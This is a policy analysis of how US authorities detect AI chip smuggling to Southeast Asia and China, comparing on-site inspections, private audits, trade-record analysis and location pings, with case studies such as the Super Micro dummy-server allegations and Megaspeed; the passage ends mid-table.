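An inspector does not have to count every chip. Suppose a data center should hold 10,000 chips and 5 percent of them are missing. The inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the seller's records and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 95 percent chance of being a chip that is still there, so the chance that all 60 are there is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 5 percent:

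chance of finding a gap = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The number of chips an inspector needs to check depends on the share that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the data center. If half the chips are missing, checking five at random is enough for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300.

This works only if someone visits the site. If BIS visits 2 percent of sites each year, chosen at random, the yearly chance of finding the gap is 0.02 × 0.95, or about 2 percent. Over five years, a smuggler would still have a better than 90 percent chance of not being caught. The table shows how the yearly chance changes with the number and thoroughness of visits, again with 5 percent of the chips missing.

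| Sites visited in a year | 10 serial numbers per visit | 60 serial numbers per visit | Every chip counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| 10 percent | 4% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50 percent | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| All sites, once each | 40% | 95% | 100% |

End-use checks are limited mainly by the number of visits. An inspector who already checks 60 chips gains almost nothing by counting all 10,000, while doubling the number of visits would double the chance of detection. The 2 percent visit rate is only an example, since nobody has published the share of sites with AI chips that BIS visits.

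BIS does not choose sites at random, and good targeting can make up for a small number of visits. If half of all smugglers were among the 2 percent of sites that looked most suspicious, BIS could catch nearly half of all smugglers by checking only those sites. BIS reports that almost 20 percent of its checks related to Russia and Belarus ended as unfavorable or unverified, and considers this a sign that its checks work. But most of those checks were unverified, meaning the officers had not established what happened to the goods. The Office of Inspector General also found that analysts chose targets by searching millions of shipping records by hand, and that most of the analysts it interviewed did not know or use BIS's targeting guidelines. One analyst looked at shipments up to five years old, which is far too late for AI chips because they can be in China within weeks.

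### Staged servers in the Super Micro case

The sampling calculation assumes that an inspector can tell a real server from a fake one. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say smugglers took advantage of inspectors who might not be able to tell the difference.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the charges in March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including about $510 million worth in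 a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers. Prosecutors say the defendants therefore placed thousands of dummies, non-working copies of the servers, where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases. Some were in a rented warehouse for a Super Micro audit in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies again, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they then put on the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. The Justice Department calls it an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the inspectors were fooled.

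If this account is right, an inspector could have picked 60 or 600 serial numbers and found a matching sticker for each. Switching on or opening a single server would have exposed the fraud. More visits don't help if inspectors only read labels, but this weakness is much easier to fix than the shortage of visits. Checking a server properly takes a few minutes and someone who knows what the inside should look like. Inspectors may also have to insist on power and a network connection, because a buyer can say that servers in a warehouse are awaiting installation.

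The case also suggests a risk in relying on sellers to run audits, since Liaw was one of Super Micro's most senior people and allegedly deceived its compliance team. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Super Micro said that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it was cooperating with the investigation. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

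Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, AsiaOne reported in October (*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial was due to start in November, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea, which also covers obstruction of justice, makes the story of the dummies more credible, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did.

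### Advance notice and video

BIS normally tells the company or its government before an inspection, which makes it possible to stage a warehouse for the visit. It gives notice because the officer may have to fly in, someone has to open the server rooms, and a government that learns of unannounced American inspections on its territory may forbid them altogether.

Rehman criticizes the Chip Security Act because the inspections it offers as one option need only be "periodic", so a company could know the date long in advance and move incriminating goods. Rehman wants inspections to be random or held at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

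A day's notice might be a workable compromise. An honest data center operator can arrange an escort in that time, but a smuggler would struggle to bring several hundred servers back from Shenzhen. BIS could write the buyer's consent to such visits into the license, but that would not secure the consent of the buyer's government. The inspector should also keep the chosen serial numbers secret until arrival, or the company could borrow or buy back just those chips. Short notice is less effective against dummies, which a smuggler can keep ready in a warehouse, as the alleged reuse of the August dummies suggests.

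Video inspections would be faster and cheaper than physical visits. An auditor calls the data center and directs an employee with a camera from rack to rack to show particular servers. Without travel, one auditor could inspect several sites in a day at an hour's notice. IAPS warns that video is easier to stage than a physical visit and that a company could use AI to fake what the auditor sees. Unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to pull out a certain server and unplug a cable, make faking harder, but AI-generated video keeps improving. The auditor also can't be sure that the building on the screen is the one named in the license. Video is probably best for deciding which sites to visit, because a company that can't show 60 servers on camera should have to explain why, but showing them doesn't rule out diversion.

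### Inspectors for hire

If BIS can't make enough visits, private companies could make them instead. Grunewald proposes that importers of certain goods, including AI chips, should have to hire an export auditor accredited by BIS. The auditor would visit data centers at random, compare the number of servers with the number expected and examine a few closely. It would report signs of a violation to BIS, which would keep the power to investigate and punish. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and start-ups could apply for accreditation. BIS could make hiring an auditor a license condition, or exempt buyers who hire one from needing a license.

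According to the proposal, about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give an estimated 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. That is 840 inspections a year, nearly half as many as BIS makes worldwide for all controlled goods. At this rate, if the single officer for Southeast Asia and Australia had spent all 135 yearly visits on AI chips, those visits could have covered about 160,000 chips, and Megaspeed alone reportedly bought more than 136,000.

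The audits would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of the chips' price. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which seems plausible for local staff but low for a team that has to fly in. Even at ten times the estimate, a buyer would pay very little for audits compared with the chips. BIS would need three people for two to five months to set up the program and 6 to 14 people to run it. By comparison, the administration's budget request would add 370 enforcement positions.

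The 95 percent figure assumes that auditors visit large sites more often. That covers the most chips per visit, but smugglers can choose small sites. If visits were strictly proportional to the number of chips, 840 visits per million chips would mean about one visit for every 1,200 chips. A company with 10,000 chips would get about eight visits a year, and one with 400 chips would get one every three years. The small-lot smugglers in Grunewald and Fist's model could have left by then. Auditors would need to visit every buyer at least once early on, however few chips it had, which would raise the cost.

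Incentives are a more serious problem. The importer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for finding missing chips may lose customers to a less strict competitor, and a smuggler would look for the least strict one. Grunewald expects competition to produce cheaper and better methods, but it could also lower quality along with price, because the importer doesn't necessarily want the audit to succeed. Manufacturers would have a further conflict of interest if they did the audits, because they would be investigating their own customers.

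The proposed remedies are accreditation, BIS approval of each audit plan in advance, and penalties for auditors that fail to carry out their plans. These should prevent the crudest abuse, in which an auditor signs a report without visiting. They are weaker against an auditor that makes every planned visit but inspects carelessly. Such an auditor could check the stickers in a warehouse full of dummies and avoid a penalty because it followed the plan exactly.

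BIS could go further by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all importers, so that no auditor depended on a customer's goodwill. It could also repeat a random sample of audits. Without some check like this, it would not know how good the audits were. Repeating 5 percent of them would take about 42 visits a year per million chips, which even a small staff could manage. An auditor that had missed an obvious fraud could then lose its accreditation and all its customers.

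### Checks in the three test cases

A pre-license check could stop case A before any chips leave the seller. An officer who visits the front company's address would find an office, or perhaps nothing. The officer could ask where the servers will go and visit any data center the company names. The new license requirement for Malaysia gives BIS a chance to make such checks, but BIS made only 54 pre-license checks in fiscal year 2025, against about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025. It would have to make many more to check even the new buyers in five countries. A front company that claims an American parent would need no license and so would avoid the check.

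In case A, a visit after shipment comes too late to stop the chips from being diverted, and the front company may also be gone. The visit can still lead investigators to the distributor. Visits could be more useful if BIS or an auditor made them within weeks of the first delivery and the second shipment were held until the buyer passed.

In case B the chips are at first where they should be, so a single visit soon after delivery is almost useless, and possibly harmful if BIS relies on the result for years. The 2,400 H100s kept in a Malaysian data center in case Nvidia's staff came would have passed such a visit, because they were really there. Later visits at random times are much more likely to catch the company. If it has sent half its chips to China, an inspector who asks to see five chosen at random will almost certainly find at least one missing, even if the racks at the front of the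 hall are full. The company could fill the empty spaces with dummies, but in a working data center it would have to explain why they use no power and serve no customers.

Checking serial numbers would find nothing wrong in case C, because every chip is present. An inspector might notice that engineers take instructions from someone who isn't on the company's organization chart, or that nearly all the computing goes to one customer, but a careful owner can hide these signs during an afternoon visit. An accounting firm with access to bank records and contracts would have a better chance of finding out who paid for the chips. Grunewald's auditors would have to verify the end user as well as look for missing chips, so BIS could require this access in their audit plans.

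## Trade records and ownership data

BIS can make only a few visits, so it has to choose its targets well, and it finds them mainly through trade and ownership records. Analysts can search these records without the buyer's permission, even if the chips are switched off. Journalists and nonprofit researchers use many of the same records, and much of what the public knows about Megaspeed comes from their work.

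### What analysts search

| Record | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| US export filings | Exporter, foreign recipient, goods, value and license | US government |
| Foreign customs records | Importer, supplier, description, quantity and value | For some countries, anyone who buys the data |
| Chinese procurement notices | What a public body wants or has bought, often with supplier and price | Anyone, while they stay online |
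| Company registers | Founding date, address, directors, shareholders | Varies by country |

The US government keeps export filings confidential, so outside researchers rely mostly on foreign customs data, which commercial platforms such as ImportGenius and Big Trade Data compile and sell.

Procurement notices let researchers trace chip diversion starting from the Chinese end. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 organizations, from military units to shell companies. Many notices named the Nvidia product openly, perhaps because selling controlled chips is legal inside China.

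However, a tender notice shows only that a buyer wants chips, not that any were delivered. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, call the documents they study the Chinese military's "AI wish list". Even a signed contract seldom shows which exporter the chips came from.

### How analysts build a lead

The simplest lead is a shipment that should have needed a license and probably had none. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that investigates with public sources, described shipments of 8 and 16 A100s from a Vietnamese company, Etron Vietnam Technologies, to Elb International in Hong Kong in July and October 2024. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The group looked up Elb in Hong Kong's company register and found a press article that identified it as the purchasing subsidiary of an electronics manufacturer listed in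 Shanghai. Etron also had links to a Chinese company's website. Finding these connections took two or three searches, but they don't show whether anyone had a license or who used the 24 chips.

Analysts can also compare what one country reports exporting with what its partner reports importing. Suppose Malaysia records $100 million of server exports to Hong Kong in a year, and Hong Kong records $400 million of server imports from Malaysia. Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values do not, but that explains a difference of only a few percent. Most of the rest could be servers that left Malaysia under another description, or goods in transit that Malaysian customs did not count as exports. Analysts can identify a suspicious route this way, but not the companies using it.

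For a single buyer, the best test is often whether its data centers could hold what it imported. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts. If a cloud company has imported 10,000 H100s, it has 1,250 servers and needs about

1,250 servers × 10 kW = 12.5 megawatts

to run them all at full load. If it has leased only 5 megawatts, it can run 500 servers, or 4,000 chips. The other 6,000 are in storage, in a building the analyst doesn't know about, or gone.

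Company registers help identify the buyer. A firm that is a few months old and imports $50 million of servers deserves a closer look. A shared director, address or phone number can link companies that present themselves as unrelated, which matters for any rule that smugglers can evade by splitting orders between companies. In its study of verification methods, IAPS recommends that sellers run such searches automatically before export, but does not consider them suitable for ongoing monitoring. Analysts can repeat a search, but they will find a new owner only after someone has filed the change.

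### What C4ADS found

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data. For an earlier New York Times investigation, C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan and send similar hardware on.

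Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 1, 2025 and January 15, 2026, the period covered by the new study's procurement search. The chips were often a small part of a large order for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers without a known license to sell Nvidia products. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet published in July, gives examples. A state-owned research institute bought four A100s for a "communications management platform" from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. A maritime university wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely but had not yet awarded the contract.

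The trade data contained 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

These amounts are tiny compared with estimates of all smuggling. At $25,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would have held about 540 chips, which brings the study's total to around 600. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 466,000 chips, nearly 800 times as many. The two figures are compatible because C4ADS counted only chips that a document explicitly mentioned, and Kondi writes that the findings almost certainly understate the true volume. But the large estimates have to rest on other evidence.

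The method also tends to find smugglers who are careless or unaware of the rules, such as a trader who declares Nvidia A100s on a shipment to Hong Kong. An organized ring relabels its servers, so a search for Nvidia products won't find them.

The search period ended on the day BIS began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case, so a similar search now might also find legal purchases.

### Megaspeed

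Trade data has been far more useful in the much larger Megaspeed case. The company imported its chips into Southeast Asia openly, so nobody had a reason to disguise those shipments.

In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* described how Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and set up a Malaysian subsidiary, which soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products. According to ImportGenius records, most of these products came from the US branch of a Chinese company already under sanctions for supplying China's military. Bloomberg later calculated a total of $4.6 billion from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data through November 2025, and more than half of the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to Thairath Online.

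Bloomberg then compared the imports with the chips in Megaspeed's data centers and found the apparent shortfall of tens of thousands. Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in place. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

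In two further cases, customs data gave a fuller picture of Megaspeed's chips than Nvidia's own account did. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays both findings from Bloomberg. Nvidia told US officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, but its count was 50,000 too low. Malaysian records also show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Nvidia says it had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June and has since sent only parts and replacements, with the Commerce Department's permission. Hardware partners may have delivered the chips from earlier orders, but the ban as Nvidia describes it does not explain the shipment.

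None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). By November 11, 2026, no one had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia. On November 17, the two departments still referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". When BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List later that month, it cited a "significant risk" that the company was or would become involved in diversion. BIS did not claim that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*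 (2026).

The company's ownership is also unclear. Kondi describes a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. US officials reportedly believe that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, is a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies. Megaspeed rents chips to the Chinese company Alibaba, which US rules permitted at the time. If all the chips are still in Southeast Asia and Megaspeed has no Chinese parent, the imports may have been entirely legal. If it has a hidden Chinese parent, the sales needed a license even if every chip stayed there. Megaspeed could therefore be an example of case B, case C, both or neither.

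Better data might not have led to faster action against Megaspeed. According to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accuses the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that the company was moving Nvidia technology to China.

### Where the records mislead

Customs codes are the same worldwide only for the first six digits, which are too broad to single out AI chips. Laptops and AI servers both come under heading 8471, and an ordinary office server usually has the same six digits as a server with eight H100s. Analysts therefore depend on the shipper's description of the goods, and most of their searches will miss a shipment labeled "tea" or "toys". Buyers can also falsify paperwork when they place an order. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes a March 2026 case in which US authorities arrested three people accused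 of ordering 750 servers for about $170 million and signing false certifications.

Many shipments never appear in US filings. A server that goes from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia and then to Hong Kong never enters the United States. A domestic sale leaves no export filing either. Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in 2025, first agreed to buy over 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo. Lenovo told The Wire China that it was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork.

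Foreign governments have the same difficulty. In Singapore's $390 million fraud case, the Dell and Super Micro servers had gone to Malaysia, but Singaporean minister K. Shanmugam said the authorities did not know for certain whether that was their final destination, according to Fortune (2025). Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States for information.

The records also arrive late. Bloomberg reported the November 2025 imports almost exactly a year after they happened. Government analysts can get some data much sooner, but even a month is a long delay when moving a server from Malaysia to Shenzhen takes a few days.

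Finally, many re-exports look suspicious but are innocent. Owners return faulty servers for repair, sell used ones and move equipment between their own data centers, and goods pass through Hong Kong on the way elsewhere. Because legitimate shipments far outnumber smuggled ones, even a good search produces mostly false leads. Suppose 100 of 10,100 shipments are diversions. A search that flags 80 percent of the diversions and 5 percent of the legitimate shipments would produce 80 real leads and 500 false ones. An analyst would have to investigate about seven flagged shipments to find one diversion. This is manageable with enough staff and good software, but IAPS describes BIS's technology as outdated.

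### Proposals for better data

The notification duty that Grunewald and Fist propose would also cover re-exports and changes of owner outside the United States, so it would fill the largest gap, which comes after the first sale. They think BIS could introduce it without a new law. If a reseller in Malaysia received 2,000 chips and reported passing on 500, BIS would know to ask it about the other 1,500. A smuggler would not report the last step to China, but the record would end with the last company that did report, and that company would have to explain where its chips are.

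The proposed threshold of 100 chips in three months would let a company move 400 a year without reporting them. A typical vendor in Grunewald and Fist's model sells about 1,560 a year and could move them through four such companies. A lower threshold would catch more of these sales but create more paperwork for small, honest buyers.

The license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries now gives BIS some of the same information, since applications name the buyer. A notification duty would add more in countries that BIS did not add to its list, such as India, one of the three transit countries in the C4ADS study.

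A chip registry would keep a current list of each chip's serial number, owner and location. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* recommended one. It would be particularly useful when a smuggled chip turns up. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese marketplaces, many with photos. If a photo showed a serial number, BIS could look up the last registered owner and work back from there. Without a registry, BIS has to ask Nvidia, the server maker and each reseller in turn. But the registry would rely on owners' reports, so someone would have to check at least a sample of them for accuracy.

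Exporting countries can also make their own rules. On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that companies need a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or send them through the country. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an unlisted item that they suspect someone will misuse. The rule gives Malaysian officers a basis in their own law to stop a shipment to Hong Kong, which US export rules alone do not provide. Permit records could also help distinguish honest re-exports from diversion. But smugglers who relabel their servers will not apply for permits, and BIS can use the records only if Malaysia shares them.

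People who pack servers into crates labeled as toys could reveal smuggling that no reporting rule will catch. Grunewald and Fist therefore also want Congress to pay whistleblowers, modeled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalty.

### Records in the three test cases

In case A, the servers are sealed and offline, so they can't answer a ping, but this doesn't affect a search of import records. If the front company imports the servers itself, an analyst can see a young firm with no data center buying hardware worth millions. If it buys them from a distributor already in Malaysia, only the distributor appears in the import records, and BIS would need the license application or a notification of the change of owner to identify the front company. The onward shipment to Hong Kong is probably falsely described, so a search is unlikely to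 find it.

The records are useful even if they become available after the front company has closed, because the people behind it often need the same distributor, freight company or nominee director for the next one. An analyst who has traced one front company has a good chance of recognizing its successor before the successor's second or third order ships.

Comparing imports with data center capacity works best in Case B, as the Megaspeed investigation suggests. It detects only large shortfalls, because an outsider can rarely estimate a company's usable power to within 5 percent. If a company had imported 10,000 chips, 500 missing chips would go unnoticed, while 5,000 would stand out. The company can also claim that the missing chips are in a warehouse, which someone then has to inspect. The inspector at least knows from import records how many chips to expect, and the company cannot easily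 alter those records afterwards.

In case C, the trade records and every location check look normal. Ownership data can still expose the hidden parent, for example through a director who also works for a Chinese company or a supplier that belongs to one. But registers list whoever the company has declared, and some are closed to the public. Singapore requires companies to keep a register of the people who control them, but only the authorities can inspect it. Investigators usually need legal powers to get the bank records that would show who paid for the chips. BIS can put a company on the Entity List because of a risk, as it did with Megaspeed, but prosecutors would have to prove who owns the company to convict the owner.

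## Cost, coverage and evasion resistance side by side

BIS cannot afford to use every tool everywhere, so it needs to know what each one achieves for its cost. The main quantitative evidence comes from *Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise explained the results in the interview with Tavenner.

### The CSET study

The study compares methods of location verification with one another. It covers five categories:

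- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends chips to an inspector;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools, with which a company keeps track of its own hardware;
- geolocation mechanisms, which include GPS, methods based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

Under CSET's four criteria, a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that BIS should be able to confirm the result without relying on the owner's word, that the result should be precise enough to show a violation and hard for a smuggler to fake, and that BIS should be able to repeat the check when it wants to.

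Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. For example, a smuggler can fake a GPS signal or stage a video, and the owner controls the inventory software.

The effectiveness of mail-in inspections is less clear, and sources disagree about it. IAPS rates a similar method, random return requests, as highly effective, the same rating it gives on-site inspections and pings. The owner gets short notice to send in particular chips, so a smuggler would first have to get them back from China. That would be quite possible with a generous deadline, which may partly explain the disagreement. IAPS gives video inspections a medium rating and checks of export documents a low one, because companies can forge the documents.

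Physical inspections deserve their good rating only if inspectors check people as well as servers. According to IAPS, one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm during an inspection, in addition to the use of dummy servers. IAPS recommends that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance and check them on arrival.

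CSET then compared the two methods that had passed, physical inspections and pings, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. For each scenario, it modeled the cost of each method and the expected number of diverted chips detected. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

This result is plausible because an inspector has to travel to a site for each new check, while a server can ping the same chip every day at almost no extra cost. A result this one-sided is also unlikely to depend on one wrong price. But all the scenarios share the same model, and running it ten million times would not correct the error if it leaves out something that makes pings less useful in practice.

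Feldgoise acknowledges that pings have serious limitations and wants physical inspections to supplement them, especially to follow up on alarms. According to the study, it is unknowable how much smuggling either method would deter.

The cost model leaves out country caps, buyer vetting and trade-data analytics because none of them checks a chip's location. It therefore supports choosing pings over inspections, but it does not show whether BIS should spend its next million dollars on pings or on more license officers.

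### Counting the chips a tool finds

A simple formula allows a rough comparison across more of the tools:

chips found = chips diverted × share the tool can observe × chance of detection when observed

"Found" here means BIS learns of a violation, whether or not it recovers the chips. The second factor is the tool's coverage of diverted chips, and the third depends mostly on how well the tool resists evasion.

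Suppose exporters ship a million chips to Southeast Asia in a year and smugglers divert 100,000 of them. Front companies like the one in case A take 50,000, real data centers like the one in case B take 40,000, and hidden owners as in case C get 10,000. These numbers are invented, and so are the following assumptions:

- **Pings:** 70 percent of the chips have the necessary software. Owners must report chips that do not reply, and 10 percent of the missing chips pass as broken.
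- **On-site visits:** Inspectors reach sites with 30 percent of the chips each year, but they reach only 5 percent of a front company's chips before it ships them on. They miss a tenth of the diversion they could see, and nine tenths of the hidden owners.
- **Trade and ownership records:** Most imports appear in the records, but analysts recognize only one diversion in five, and one hidden owner in ten.
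- **License review:** 80 percent of the chips need a license. BIS recognizes 40 percent of front companies and hidden owners, but only 5 percent of the real data centers that will later divert chips.

In each table cell, the first percentage is the share of diverted chips the tool can observe, and the second is the chance of detection.

| Tool | Case A: 50,000 chips | Case B: 40,000 chips | Case C: 10,000 chips | Chips found |
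|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | 70% × 90% | 70% × 90% | 70% × 0% | 56,700 |
| On-site visits | 5% × 90% | 30% × 90% | 30% × 10% | 13,350 |
| Trade and ownership records | 60% × 20% | 80% × 20% | 80% × 10% | 13,200 |
| License review | 80% × 40% | 80% × 5% | 80% × 40% | 20,800 |
| Country cap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For license review, "found" means BIS refuses the sale, so those chips never reach the smuggler. The totals cannot be added together, because two tools may find the same chips. The 20 percent figure for trade records may well be too high, because the documents Kondi searched mentioned only about 600 restricted chips.

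Pings find by far the most chips in the example, but only because it assumes 70 percent coverage. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has not said what share of its chips that is, but Megaspeed alone reportedly bought more, at 136,000 GPUs. If coverage in the example were 10 percent, pings would find 8,100 chips, fewer than any other tool except the cap.

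Coverage should be measured as the share of *diverted* chips that can be tracked, because smugglers can choose which chips they buy. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. The system would not have covered the 2,400 H100s in the rented Malaysian data center or the H100s and H200s in the Hsu case. Even if 70 percent of all exported chips answered pings, a smuggler could buy from the other 30 percent. Switching to older chips would at least reduce the computing power that China gets from each smuggled chip, because they are slower.

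A legal requirement to track chips could raise coverage considerably. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott signaled support for bills on chip sales to China that members of the Senate Banking Committee want in the year-end defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In November, the Chip Security Act had been among the candidates for inclusion. The act would still leave out most chips already abroad, so coverage would grow only as owners replaced or resold them.

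The example can also give a cost per chip found. Assume that pings cost $1 million a year and that inspectors make 300 visits at $3,000 each, or $900,000:

- pings: $1,000,000 ÷ 56,700 = about $18 per chip found;
- visits: $900,000 ÷ 13,350 = about $67 per chip found.

This ranking matches the CSET result, though the example is invented and can't confirm it. Both costs are tiny compared with the price of an H100, about $25,000. Even if each visit cost ten times as much, finding a diverted chip through inspections would cost less than 3 percent of the chip's price. The lower cost of pings is a good reason to introduce them first, but it does little to justify giving up inspections.

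### Who pays

The US government would pay only a small part of the cost of tracking. The Congressional Budget Office's $12 million estimate for the Chip Security Act assumes that each additional employee costs an average of $240,000 a year. At the same rate, the BIS staff for Grunewald's private auditor program would cost about $1.4 million to $3.4 million a year. Tracking and private audits would therefore cost the government about the same, and the main difference is in what companies would pay.

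Under a ping system, the chipmaker has to write the software, and somebody has to run the landmark servers. An early IAPS estimate, from 2024, puts the cost at less than $1 million for several years, assuming a software-only system.

Later work suggests that the cost depends heavily on the design. CSET puts the number of landmark servers at 39 to 500, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical think-tank commentary. Spread over five years, the early estimate of $1 million would provide about $5,100 per server each year for 39 servers, but only $400 for 500, before any spending on software development. The estimate therefore fits a small network much better than a global one.

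CSET also considered three places where a chip could sign its replies. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but nobody can add it to chips that customers already have. CSET recommends firmware, the built-in software that controls a device at a low level, as a compromise. Firmware presumably costs more than IAPS assumed, but even ten times the IAPS figure would be $10 million over five years, the price of about 400 H100s.

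Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia does not charge for Fleet Intelligence. Buyers still have to install the software, explain why chips have stopped reporting and perhaps connect systems they would rather keep offline.

R Street Institute argues that they would also bear a security risk. The chip would sign its replies in its trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects data even from the computer's own operating system. R Street Institute fears that a new network path into this area would expose it to attack and defeat its purpose. It also fears that attackers could target the landmark servers. The risk to the isolated area depends on the design, because ordinary software could pass it a random number to sign, so it would not need its own network connection. Still, one successful attack on a large cloud company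 could easily cost more than the whole tracking system, and none of the dollar figures above include that risk.

Grunewald estimates that private audits would cost importers about $2.50 per chip per year, which he calls an upper bound. License requirements and validated end-user programs mostly require buyers to wait, hire guards and complete paperwork, and there are no comparable totals for these burdens.

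Country caps cost the government little, since BIS only has to add up the licenses it issues. Chipmakers lose sales, though, and honest buyers go without chips. The diffusion rule's caps never took effect, so there are no sales figures from which to measure these losses. In the earlier example of a country whose buyers want 300,000 H100s over three years, a cap of 50,000 would prevent the sale of 250,000 chips. If smugglers' share stays at 20 percent, 200,000 of those would have gone to honest buyers. At $25,000 each, that is $5 billion in lost legitimate sales.

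Chipmakers would not necessarily lose the full $5 billion. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them in another country, and the refused buyer may then rent computing power there. CSIS judged that Huawei and other Chinese companies could not fill the gap in the short term, because Huawei was at least one to two generations behind. The longer-term worry is that refused buyers will help Chinese chipmakers catch up. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that permitting H200 sales does not seem to be altering China's push to make its own chips. This weakens the argument that American sales keep China dependent, but does not show what a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would do.

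Tracking could reduce sales too. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to increase the number of export licenses BIS denies, but does not say by how much. Some of the lost sales would presumably have been to smugglers, and the controls are meant to prevent those.

### The tools compared

The evasion resistance entries in the table below are judgments, because no one has measured how hard each tool is to defeat. Coverage is as of December 2026, except for the caps, where it is based on the diffusion rule as written.

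| Tool | Cost | Coverage | Evasion resistance | Case A: sealed servers | Case B: real data center | Case C: hidden owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | Low: early estimate under $1 million for several years, plus BIS staff | Over 100,000 Nvidia GPUs; share of all chips unknown | High against traders, lower against states | Reveal missing chips, but weeks late | Strong | No help |
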